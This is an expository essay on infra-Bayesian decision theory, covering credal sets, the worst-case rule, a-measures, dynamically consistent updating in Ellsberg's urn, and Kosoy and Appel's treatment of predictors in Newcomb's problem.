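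Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gets closer to Kosoy's theorem with a version of Solomonoff's predictor that has a reflective oracle. Each of Kusum's incomplete models gives computable lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is 1. If the true probabilities stay within these limits, the predictor's forecasts converge to that range with probability 1. The expected sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the range is then at most proportional to the length of the program that computes the limits, plus a constant.

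The proof compares the predictor with a copy of itself that replaces any forecast outside the range with the nearest permitted value. With the oracle, this copy is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, so the predictor cannot do much worse than the copy in the long run. The two-hypothesis Bayesian had no such copy among its hypotheses. Kosoy's theorem covers many more kinds of incomplete model, but these results show that an ideal Bayesian can learn patterns like the even bits without being able to fully describe the sequence. None of these predictors is computable, and an agent must also decide what to do about the bits that the pattern leaves open.

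### Betting against a better predictor

Gelb's second example is about such a decision. Two yes-or-no questions, A and B, have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask Bob, a Bayesian. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse. He gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets.

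Bob has one joint distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his bet does not affect either. Once he hears the question, he must give yes or no a probability of at least one half, whatever his distribution is. He therefore always expects to gain at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 from one of the bets, and he takes it. But the answers he plans to give to the two questions are both right with a probability of only 1/4, and otherwise Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. On average, he loses 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10 = $0.475 per round.

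Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. The term is a little strong here, since Bob wins a quarter of the rounds and his loss becomes nearly certain only over many of them. A classic Dutch book also relies on inconsistent probabilities, but Bob's are consistent. He loses because he leaves out the possibility that Omega's choice depends on how he will bet. A Bayesian who included that possibility would refuse the bets. Gelb acknowledges this, though she considers it an odd causal structure to believe in. The example shows that consistent probabilities do not protect a Bayesian from an environment outside the prior.

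Gelb's infra-Bayesian, Ingrid, can refuse without modeling how Omega predicts her. Her belief is a credal set, which the next section defines. It contains every joint distribution in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely, with no restriction on how Omega chooses the question. She judges each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set, which is −$0.475 for any pair of planned bets and $0 for refusing.

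By refusing, she would give up five cents per round if the questioner were harmless and picked questions at random. If she can toss a coin that Omega cannot foresee, answering by coin toss is also a better policy than refusing. Either she or Bob would then be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would gain five cents per round on average under every distribution in her set.

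## Ellsberg's urn: beliefs as sets of probabilities and the worst-case rule

Ingrid refused Omega's bets because she assigned no probability to which question Omega would ask. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a simpler choice in which many people behave much as she did. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each of four possible bets pays one dollar if the ball has a winning color for that bet.

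| Bet | Number of winning balls | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black-or-yellow than on red-or-yellow. No single probability distribution is consistent with both preferences. If r, k and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, the first preference requires r > k. The second requires k + y > r + y, which means k > r. A person's attitude to money can't explain the conflict, because all four bets have the same prize.

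Uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. An agent can represent it with a credal set, a nonempty set of probability distributions that is convex, like Kosoy's incomplete models, and closed, meaning it contains its limit points. The credal set for the urn contains every distribution that gives red probability 1/3, black some probability q between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the rest.

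The worst-case rule, which economists call maxmin expected utility, ranks options by their lower expectation, the smallest expected value over the set of distributions. It ranks red (1/3) above black (0), and black-or-yellow (2/3) above red-or-yellow (1/3), as most people do, although no single distribution produces both preferences. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy compares this rule to imagining an adversary who selects a distribution from the set. She and Appel call the adversary Murphy. Murphy makes all the non-red balls yellow against a bet on black, and black against a bet on red-or-yellow.

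Lower expectations don't add up as ordinary expectations do. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0, but the two together are worth 2/3. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow, so the coin toss is as good as a bet on red.

### Where the parts come from

According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set", and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability on such sets. Walley's central concept, the lower prevision, is the highest price at which a person would buy a gamble. For the bet on black, this price is 0, and the lowest price at which they would sell it is 2/3. They would not trade at prices in between, whereas a Bayesian has a single price for both buying and selling.

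Levi and Walley proposed rules for choosing that don't rely on the worst case. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Walley's maximality excludes an option only if some alternative is better under every distribution. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast both with the worst-case rule in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. In the urn, red is the better bet if q is below 1/3 and black is better if q is above it, so both rules permit either bet, which allows the usual preference but doesn't explain it.

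Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. In their setup, an option assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world. Several of their axioms are standard. For example, the ranking of options is complete and transitive, and an option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. They changed the independence axiom. Under the usual version, anyone who prefers option f to option g must also prefer a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h, for any third option h.

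Ellsberg's bettors violate this. Let f be the bet on red, g the bet on black and h the bet on yellow. A coin toss between red and yellow has a worst-case expectation of 1/6, and one between black and yellow has 1/3, so mixing in the yellow bet reverses the ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when h gives the same lottery in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either. They prove that a person satisfies all the axioms exactly when some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions reproduce their choices through the worst-case rule, and that this set is unique.

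But the set is inferred from choices, and it may not match what the person knows about the urn. Someone who considers only values of q between 0.3 and 0.4 ranks each pair of bets the same way as someone who considers every value from 0 to 2/3. A wide set may therefore reflect a strong dislike of uncertainty as much as a lack of information.

Robust control began in engineering, as the design of controllers that work for every system close to a given model. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics. Their decision maker has a reference distribution P but doesn't fully trust it, and values an option at the minimum, over all distributions Q, of

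E_Q[u] + θ·D(Q‖P).

Here u is the utility, D(Q‖P) is the relative entropy, which measures how far Q departs from P, and θ sets the size of the penalty. If P is a fair coin, θ is 1 and heads pays one dollar, the value is about 0.38 instead of 0.50. The minimizing Q gives heads a probability of about 0.27. Lowering that probability further would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the expected payoff. In 2006, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini gave axioms for a general version that allows other penalties.

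Distrusting a model doesn't always change what one should do. *Misspecification Averse Estimation* (2026) applies related preferences to statistics and finds that the ordinary maximum likelihood estimator is still optimal in some settings.

A robust Markov decision process gives each state and action a set of possible transition probabilities. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) gives the example of a robot that tries twice to move to the next point, where each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If the robot stays put after a failure, its chance of advancing two points is between 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A planner can find the worst case by working backward one step at a time if Murphy may choose a new probability at each step.

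Infra-Bayesianism represents beliefs as sets of probabilities, as Levi and Walley did, and uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision rule. It also includes penalties like those in robust control and environments with sets of transition probabilities. These ideas are partly rediscoveries. According to *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), Kosoy and Appel heard of Walley's work only after finishing most of their own.

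Kosoy and Appel mainly added learning. In a standard robust control problem the designer supplies the set, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses, each with its own sets, and must learn which hypotheses hold. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* draws the same contrast with smoothed online learning, in which an adversary may choose any distribution that isn't too concentrated. Those distributions form a credal set, but the learner knows that set from the start. Kosoy and Appel also added an update rule and a treatment of environments that predict the agent, which later sections cover.

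Sets of transitions also let an agent ignore detail. Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes merging many states of an ordinary Markov decision process into a few coarse ones. The agent then has no beliefs about what happens inside a coarse state but still has a performance guarantee for the original process.

### A scale and a constant

Credal sets are sufficient for the urn before anyone draws a ball, but Kosoy and Appel needed something more general for updating. After an observation, an agent must remember how probable each distribution made the observation and how much reward it had expected in the cases that did not occur. Kosoy and Appel record the probability in a scale factor and the reward in an additive constant.

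An a-measure on a finite set of outcomes is a pair (m, b), in which m gives each outcome a nonnegative weight and b is a nonnegative number. The weights need not add up to 1. If they add up to λ, one can write m as λμ, where μ is a probability distribution (any distribution will do if λ is 0). As adamShimi points out, on a finite set this makes an a-measure a point in ordinary Euclidean space, with one coordinate for each outcome and one for b. For a function f that gives each outcome a reward between 0 and 1, the value of the a-measure is

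m(f) + b = λ·E_μ[f] + b.

The lower expectation E_H(f) of a set H of a-measures is the smallest such value over the set (strictly, the greatest lower bound). An infradistribution is a set H that satisfies four conditions.

1. H is nonempty, closed and convex. Without members there would be nothing to minimize over. Adding limits and mixtures of members never lowers the smallest value, so closing the set and making it convex changes no lower expectation.

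2. H contains every a-measure whose value is at least E_H(f) for every f. Adding these also changes nothing, and it ensures that two sets with the same lower expectations are the same set. For example, moving a weight of 0.1 from an outcome to the constant never lowers the value, because no reward exceeds 1.

3. The scale factors have an upper limit among the minimal members, those that nothing else in H undercuts. This prevents a small change in the rewards from causing a large change in the lower expectation. Kosoy and Appel also use a weaker version, which only requires E_H to be uniformly continuous.

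4. H is normalized, with E_H(0) = 0 and E_H(1) = 1. A reward that is always 0 is worth 0 and a reward that is always 1 is worth 1, as with ordinary probabilities. In terms of the members, the smallest b is 0 and the smallest λ + b is 1.

The 2020 definition also allows negative weights if b is large enough to offset them. This makes the second condition easier to state, but the minimal members have no negative weights.

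If a set fails only the fourth condition, one can fix this by subtracting E_H(0) from every constant and then dividing every weight and constant by E_H(1) − E_H(0). The division is impossible when E_H(0) = E_H(1). In that case, Murphy can limit the agent to the same value whatever the rewards are. The Bayesian counterpart is updating on an event of probability zero.

Pairing each member of a credal set with the constant 0, then adding whatever the second condition requires, produces an infradistribution. Nonzero constants are useful even without updating. Suppose a designer wants a policy whose expected reward is at least g(μ) under each distribution μ. A policy meets this requirement exactly when the smallest value of E_μ[f] + 1 − g(μ) is at least 1, which is a worst-case requirement over the a-measures (μ, 1 − g(μ)). With a credal set, the designer could only demand the same minimum for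 every distribution in the set and nothing for those outside it.

### Sets and concave functions

One can also describe an infradistribution by its lower expectations alone. The function h(f) = E_H(f) is concave, meaning that a mixture of two reward functions is worth at least the same mixture of their values. It is also monotone, meaning that raising rewards never lowers the value, and uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Conversely, every function with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, which contains all pairs (m, b) such that m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. The smallest b for a given m is therefore the maximum of h(f) − m(f) over all f.

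This correspondence is a case of Legendre-Fenchel duality. Geometrically, each a-measure is a flat surface that never goes below the graph of h, and together these surfaces determine the graph. A single probability distribution corresponds to a linear h. Infra-Bayesianism only relaxes the requirement that h be linear to the requirement that it be concave, which is why much of ordinary probability theory has a counterpart in it.

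Take a coin that gives a reward of x for heads and y for tails, and suppose the probability of heads is anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. Then

h(x, y) = min(x/4 + 3y/4, 3x/4 + y/4).

We can recover the set from h by finding all triples (m₁, m₂, b) with m₁x + m₂y + b ≥ h(x, y) whenever x and y lie between 0 and 1. The graph of h consists of two flat triangles that meet along the line x = y, so we only need to check the four corners of the square. The corners give b ≥ 0, m₁ + b ≥ 1/4, m₂ + b ≥ 1/4 and m₁ + m₂ + b ≥ 1. The solutions with b = 0 and m₁ + m₂ = 1 are exactly the original distributions, with m₁ between 1/4 and 3/4. Every other solution lies on or above one of these for all rewards.

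Two a-measures can generate a set. Suppose one is a fair coin with constant 0 and the other is a coin that always lands tails, with constant 0.2. For a payoff of x on heads and y on tails, the set's lower expectation is min(x/2 + y/2, y + 0.2). An agent starts with 0.5 and may stake any amount s up to 1/3 on heads, gaining 1.5s on heads and losing s on tails. The fair coin gives a value of 0.5 + 0.25s, and the other coin gives 0.7 − s. The agent maximizes the smaller value by staking s = 0.16, where both equal 0.54.

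Without the constant, the same agent would stake nothing, and an agent sure that the coin is fair would stake the full 1/3. An agent with a credal set never has a reason to prefer a partial stake on a single bet of this kind, though it can be indifferent. The constant acts as a penalty like that of Hansen and Sargent, so the agent considers the bad coin but treats it as less plausible than the fair one.

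### A prior over sets

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has several hypotheses and a prior over them. Suppose it believes with probability 0.9 that the urn's supplier packed 30 black and 30 yellow balls, and with probability 0.1 that nothing limits the mix of those 60 balls. If the agent mixes the hypotheses using these weights, Murphy picks a distribution within each hypothesis but can't change the weights. A bet on black is then worth 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3. If Murphy could also choose the hypothesis, the agent's belief would be the convex hull of the union of the two sets, and the bet would be worth 0.

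The difference between a union and a mixture is greatest for a hypothesis under which the agent gets 0 whatever it does. Adding this hypothesis to a union makes every option worth 0, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another, while adding it to a mixture multiplies every option's value by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the hypothesis instead gives one option a slightly better worst case, that option's value in the mixture rises in proportion to the hypothesis's weight.

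### The charge of pessimism

Critics of the worst-case rule say it is far too pessimistic. Suppose a doctor can tell from the data only that a new treatment's benefit over the old one is between −0.1 and 0.8. The rule favors the old treatment, and data from more patients will not change this if it cannot narrow the range. The doctor may miss a gain of up to 0.8 to avoid a possible loss of up to 0.1.

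The rule's verdict also depends on which distributions the set includes. Consider an offer that seems certain to gain a dollar, and let the set include every distribution that gives some disaster, costing $1,000, a probability of at most ε. The lower expectation is 1 − 1001ε, which is about +$0.50 for ε = 0.0005 and −$1.00 for ε = 0.002, and the rule doesn't determine which ε is right. A Bayesian who gives the disaster probability ε must also choose ε, so this part of the objection applies to priors as well. But the Bayesian can assign probabilities to different values of ε, while an agent with a single credal set must act on the largest value the set allows.

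One defense of the worst-case rule treats the choice as a game. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, a bookie selects a distribution from the set before the agent moves, and the Nash equilibrium leads to this rule. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, likewise treats a repeated choice as a zero-sum game between the agent and an adversary. This fits an urn filled by the person who pays the winnings, but not the doctor's case, where no adversary is trying to make the doctor fail. In such cases the defense has to rest on the rule's guarantee that the agent can expect at least the lower expectation, whichever distribution in the set is true. Reasoning from the best case gives no comparable guarantee.

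Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951, which weighs the best case against the worst. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that he was mainly interested in the whole family of rules that consider only those two cases. If the worst case gets weight 0.4 and the best case 0.6, a bet on black is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, which is more than a bet on red is worth.

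Kosoy has shown that one can reproduce such a choice with the worst-case rule and a smaller set. One mixes the distribution under which the chosen option does best, here the one with 60 black balls, into every member of the original set with weight 0.6. The probability of black then ranges from 0.4 to 2/3, so an agent following the worst-case rule picks black over red. The rule is therefore less restrictive than it looks. But one must already know the optimistic choice to build the new set, so the set depends on the agent's goals as well as on the evidence.

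Another alternative, Leonard Savage's minimax regret, picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. In the doctor's case it favors the new treatment, which could fall short by at most 0.1. For the urn, it is indifferent between red and black, because either could fall short of the other by up to 1/3. The same is true of Ellsberg's other pair, so the rule doesn't reproduce the usual preferences. An early post on *minimax forecasting*, the forerunner of infra-Bayesianism, used the worst-case rule instead because the mathematics was considerably simpler. Minimax regret can also be expressed with a-measures, by setting g(μ) in the earlier construction to the best expected reward available under μ. The belief then again depends on the agent's goals.

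Kosoy's main reply is that an infra-Bayesian agent applies the worst-case rule only within each hypothesis and has a prior over many hypotheses. Someone planning a career doesn't assume they will have a fatal stroke in the next minute, though one is possible. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis that limits the probability of a stroke, learn that it holds, and plan accordingly. It remains pessimistic only about what it can't predict with any of its hypotheses. This answers the objection well when experience can distinguish the hypotheses, but it helps the doctor less. The data don't rule out harm, so the doctor's decision depends on how much prior weight the narrower hypotheses had.

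Kosoy has also suggested a justification for the worst-case rule that depends on an open problem. She asks which decision rules an agent could learn to follow well, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern what a person prefers. She considers rules that give a continuous score to the credal set for a short stretch of history. Learnability for a class of hypotheses is defined as before, with the score in place of the expected reward. For some natural classes, the worst-case rule and Hurwicz's mixtures are learnable, and rules whose score never falls when the set grows seem to be learnable too. Those rules in effect assume that whatever is unknown will help the agent. The sum of two worst-case scores for different rewards is in general not learnable.

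Kosoy doesn't know whether any other rules are learnable. If none are, the only learnable rules would be the worst-case rule, mixtures that reduce to it, and rules that assume a helpful world. That would be a strong argument for using the worst-case rule in a long-lived agent, but it would not apply to someone who bets on Ellsberg's urn only once.

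## The same urn after a draw: updating without reversing one's plans

Before anyone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, an agent that follows the worst-case rule prefers the bet on black-or-yellow, worth 2/3, to the bet on red-or-yellow, worth 1/3. Someone then draws a ball and tells the agent only that it is not yellow. The agent can still choose either bet.

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. If black had probability q, the updated probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black lies between 0 and 2/3. With yellow ruled out, red-or-yellow is now worth 1/3 and black-or-yellow is worth 0, so the agent now prefers red-or-yellow, reversing its earlier preference. Yet the agent could have planned for this message, since both bets pay a dollar on a yellow ball and its choice therefore mattered only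 if the ball was not yellow.

Dynamic consistency requires that a plan that was best in advance still be best when the time comes to carry it out. A Bayesian with a single distribution always satisfies this requirement. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) use a similar urn to show that updating each prior separately violates it.

A trader can exploit the reversal. Suppose the agent owns a red-or-yellow ticket. Before the draw, it will pay 10 cents to exchange it for a black-or-yellow ticket. If it then hears that the ball is not yellow, it will pay another 10 cents to change back. Compared with keeping its first ticket, it ends up 10 cents poorer if the ball is yellow and 20 cents poorer if it is not.

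An agent that foresees that it will change its mind can refuse the first trade, but it then has a reason to avoid free information. If it could choose freely between the tickets, it would hold the black-or-yellow ticket if it heard nothing and end up with the red-or-yellow ticket if it heard the message. It would therefore pay up to a third of a dollar not to hear the message.

### Keeping account of the excluded branch

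Updating each distribution separately discards the probability of the message and the reward on the excluded branch. An a-measure keeps the probability in its scale factor and the reward in its constant. Each distribution in the credal set starts as an a-measure with weights of 1/3 for red, q for black and 2/3 − q for yellow, and a constant of 0. The infra-Bayesian update has two steps before normalization.

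1. Delete the weights of the excluded outcomes and leave the other weights as they are. Here red keeps 1/3 and black keeps q.
2. Add to the constant the expected reward from the excluded outcomes. Both bets pay a dollar on yellow, so the constant becomes 2/3 − q.

| Bet | Value for a given q | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 | 2/3 |

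These values are the same as before the draw because the update only moves the reward for yellow from the weighted part of the sum to the constant, which leaves the total under each distribution unchanged. The agent therefore keeps its black-or-yellow ticket, so the trader earns nothing from the second exchange.

Normalization then puts the result back on the standard scale. Let f be the rewards on the outcomes that remain possible and g the rewards on the excluded ones, and write h(f, g) for the lower expectation of the two together before the update. The updated lower expectation of f is

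[h(f, g) − h(0, g)] / [h(1, g) − h(0, g)].

In the example, h(0, g) is 0, the smallest value of 2/3 − q, and h(1, g) is 1, so normalization changes nothing.

If the belief is a single distribution, the excluded outcomes contribute the same amount to every term, so that amount cancels. The formula then becomes the expected reward from the remaining outcomes divided by their probability, which is Bayes' rule. With a set of distributions, the amount generally does not cancel, because the distributions assign different probabilities to the excluded outcomes and Murphy picks the one with the lowest total.

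The denominator measures how much the agent has at stake on the observed branch, which is the difference between receiving the maximum reward there and receiving nothing. When g is 0, the denominator is the lowest probability that any member gave to the observation. If the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, the update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by this quantity instead of by the probability of the observation, as Bayes' rule would. If the agent's actions no longer matter under a hypothesis, the quantity is 0, and so is the hypothesis's new weight.

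### The price of consistency

Now suppose a yellow ball pays nothing, so the agent chooses between plain bets on red and on black. The message is the same, but the constant stays at 0. After normalization, the bet on red is worth 1 and the bet on black is worth 0, as if the ball were certainly red. When yellow paid a dollar, the updated agent behaved as if black had a probability of exactly 2/3. The agent has the same evidence about the urn in both cases, and the only difference is what a yellow ball would have paid.

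The weights of hypotheses also depend on what the agent's policy would have earned on branches that did not occur. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that the supplier packed 30 black and 30 yellow balls, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that nothing limits the mix. After the message, the first hypothesis has a weight of about 0.86 if yellow would have paid a dollar and about 0.95 if it would have paid nothing. An infra-Bayesian agent's updated belief therefore depends on its utility, and the agent has to know or estimate what it would have earned on those other branches. Kosoy conjectures that in some environments without traps it could forget everything but the current state with little loss.

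No choice of credal set can avoid the extra bookkeeping. Suppose yellow pays 50 cents, and consider two options for when the ball is not yellow. Option X pays nothing on red and 50 cents on black, while option Y pays 50 cents on red and 25 cents on black. Judged before the draw, each is worth 1/3 of a dollar. If we add 50 cents to each option's red and black payoffs, X is worth 1/2 and Y is worth 2/3. But under any credal set over red and black, two tied options stay tied when the same sum is added to every payoff. Hanany and Klibanoff prove a general result of this kind, that no update rule that always produces a credal set can preserve the agent's ranking of all the available options that pay the same on the excluded outcomes.

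### Older versions of the rule

In 2020, Kosoy and Appel counted their update rule among the framework's main innovations. Kosoy has since said that an equivalent rule appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's "Updating Ambiguous Beliefs" (1993), which describes beliefs through preferences and does not use a-measures.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rules compare options after an observation by assigning some fixed outcome to the excluded branch. Assigning the best possible outcome gives the Dempster–Shafer rule, which statisticians already used. For the urn, this rule amounts to keeping only the distribution that made the message most probable, the one with 60 black balls. Assigning the worst possible outcome gives the Geometric rule, which divides one lowest probability by another and makes red certain. These rules match the two infra-Bayesian updates above. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*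 (2017) shows that the same information can make beliefs more precise under one rule and less precise under the other.

Neither rule is dynamically consistent if an agent uses it for every decision. The Dempster–Shafer rule favors black after the message even when yellow pays nothing and the agent had planned to bet on red. The agent stays consistent only if the imagined outcome is the one its plan would have produced. Mark Machina and David Schmeidler used that version in 1992, and it has the same form as the infra-Bayesian rule. So the equivalence Kosoy mentions holds for Gilboa and Schmeidler's general construction when the imagined outcome is chosen to fit the plan.

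### Other ways out

Once yellow is ruled out, both of Ellsberg's pairs offer the agent the same choice between a bet that pays a dollar on red and one that pays a dollar on black. An agent that considers only what is still possible must pick the same color both times. Ellsberg's bettors plan to pick red when yellow pays nothing and black when yellow pays a dollar, so they must either take into account what yellow would have paid or abandon one of their plans. Economists use "consequentialism" to mean the policy of ignoring outcomes that have been ruled out.

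Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep consequentialism and separate updating, but restrict the sets an agent may have. Hanany and Klibanoff explain that Epstein and Schneider fix in advance what the agent will learn and when, and require the set to be rectangular. This means that combining the probability of an observation under one member with the updated probabilities of any other always gives a member of the set. Such sets suit the robot of the last section, for which Murphy picks a new probability at every step.

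Rectangular sets don't suit the urn. The probability that the ball is not yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the updated probability of red. A rectangular set must contain every combination of the two, including one in which red has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The agent would have to treat 10 red balls as possible although it knows that there are 30. With the smallest such set, a bet on black-or-yellow is worth 0 before the draw and a bet on red-or-yellow is worth 1/3. The agent's preference doesn't reverse after the message, but it prefers red-or-yellow from the start, which is the opposite of the preference Ellsberg described.

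Others accept the inconsistency. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* gives axioms that justify updating every distribution separately. An agent that does this can still plan sensibly by predicting its later choices and treating them as fixed, an approach that goes back to Robert Strotz in the 1950s. It then avoids the losing trades, but will sometimes pay to avoid information.

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, as Kosoy and Appel do, but keep credal sets. They require only that the option the agent chose in advance remains at least as good as any available alternative that pays the same on the excluded branch. Their most cautious rule keeps as many distributions as this requirement allows. If the agent chose black-or-yellow from Ellsberg's second pair, the rule keeps those under which black is at least as probable as red. The updated probability of black then ranges from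 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent keeps its bet. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that any such rule must also depend on which other options were available, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule depends only on the payoffs on the excluded branch. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends their approach to other decision rules, including the penalties of Hansen and Sargent.

### Whether to want such preferences at all

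Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, take these difficulties as evidence that Ellsberg's bettors are making a mistake. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after hearing an analysis that adds no new facts. They think the bettors' preferences look reasonable only until someone works out what those preferences imply once information arrives.

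One of their examples concerns sunk costs. In a version for the 90-ball urn, the agent can pay 20 cents before the draw for a ticket that pays a dollar on yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent gets a free bet on red or black whether or not it bought the ticket. A dynamically consistent agent, such as an infra-Bayesian one, bets on black if it bought the ticket and on red if it didn't. Most economists would say the ticket shouldn't affect this choice, because by then the 20 cents are gone and the ticket is worthless.

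Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that beliefs should change only in response to facts. An infra-Bayesian agent's sets and constants are not beliefs by this standard, because they also change with its payoffs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's results as caution carried over by habit from situations in which an opponent may have rigged the odds. They say this caution is sensible in those situations but a mistake with an urn that nobody manipulates.

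In November 2009 the journal *Economics and Philosophy* published a revised version of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's paper with several replies. Nehring, in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), agreed with them that existing theories had failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He proposed that a rational agent should aim for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity, and that these choices may legitimately depend on context and violate standard consistency conditions. Another reply argued that people may reasonably want to act on ambiguity-averse preferences, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein had underrated the value of these preferences in explaining economic behavior. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credited the field's pioneers with exposing a real weakness in Bayesian theory, which doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form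 one.

The critics accept that caution is rational for an agent that faces real opponents, so their critique has less force there, and infra-Bayesianism is partly meant for such cases. For other environments, Kosoy's defense is that her guarantees, such as regret bounds, apply to the whole policy as judged from the prior. An agent that reversed its plans after each observation could fall short of them. In the sunk-cost example, buying the ticket and betting on black gives at least a 2/3 chance of a dollar whatever the mix of balls, but only if the agent still bets on black after hearing that the ball is not yellow. This is a good reason to build the update into a machine that has to meet a guarantee set in advance, but a weaker reason to interpret the machine's updated state as an opinion about the color of the ball.

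## Newcomb's problem: environments that predict the agent

An infra-Bayesian agent considers what it would have earned if things had gone differently. An environment can likewise respond to what the agent would have done. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which Omega, the predictor from Gelb's betting example, offers an agent two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega has already predicted the choice and put the million in box B only if it predicted one-boxing. Its predictions are always right, so one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000.

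Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. It recommends two-boxing, because the contents of box B are already fixed and taking box A as well adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the results the agent should expect if it takes that action. It recommends one-boxing, because one-boxing is evidence that box B is full.

An environment in reinforcement learning responds only to the history and the agent's latest action, but Omega responds to the agent's policy. This makes little difference in Newcomb's problem, because an ordinary environment in which one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000 gives the same results. Kosoy notes that a standard learner learns to one-box if it plays repeatedly.

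Counterfactual mugging is harder to describe in this way. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The payment on tails depends on what the agent would do after a different history, so no function of the history and action in that round can describe it. A standard learner that looks only at what follows its actions on heads finds that refusing saves $100 every time, so it stops paying and then gets nothing on tails.

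### Making Murphy predict correctly

Kosoy treats predictors as a special case of nonrealizability, since an agent can't fully model something that predicts it. She therefore gives the agent Knightian uncertainty about the prediction. The agent's hypothesis contains one environment for each possible prediction, and Murphy chooses among them.

Newcomb's problem has two such environments. If Omega predicted one-boxing, box B is full, and the agent gets $1,000,000 by one-boxing or $1,001,000 by two-boxing. If Omega predicted two-boxing, box B is empty, and the agent gets $0 by one-boxing or $1,000 by two-boxing. Under the worst-case rule, one-boxing is worth $0 and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so the agent wrongly two-boxes. This happens because the hypothesis doesn't require the prediction to be right.

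Kosoy and Appel add this requirement in *Belief functions and decision theory* by sending the agent to Nirvana whenever its action contradicts the prediction. Nirvana is an imagined outcome that ends the history and counts as infinite reward.

| Omega's prediction | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Two-boxing | Nirvana | $1,000 |

Murphy picks the worst environment for the agent's policy, and so never one that leads to Nirvana. Against a one-boxer, Murphy therefore has to predict one-boxing. This makes one-boxing worth $1,000,000, while two-boxing is worth $1,000. Murphy's choice of environment depends on the policy, even though no individual environment does.

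Kosoy and Appel need two restrictions to make this work. For every policy, Murphy must have some choice that avoids Nirvana, because otherwise the agent would ignore everything else to pursue an infinite reward it never receives. Policies must also be deterministic. An agent that one-boxed with probability 1/2 would contradict either prediction half the time, so its expected reward would be infinite whatever Murphy did. To randomize, an agent must instead use a device in the environment, such as a coin, which may be biased or visible to Omega.

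Omega is never wrong, so the agent never observes anything that conflicts with its belief in Nirvana. Kosoy said on AXRP that she first introduced Nirvana as an ad hoc device. She and Appel then found that they could replace it with an empty set of possible next states, which represents a contradiction. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so Murphy avoids contradictions for the same reason it avoids Nirvana.

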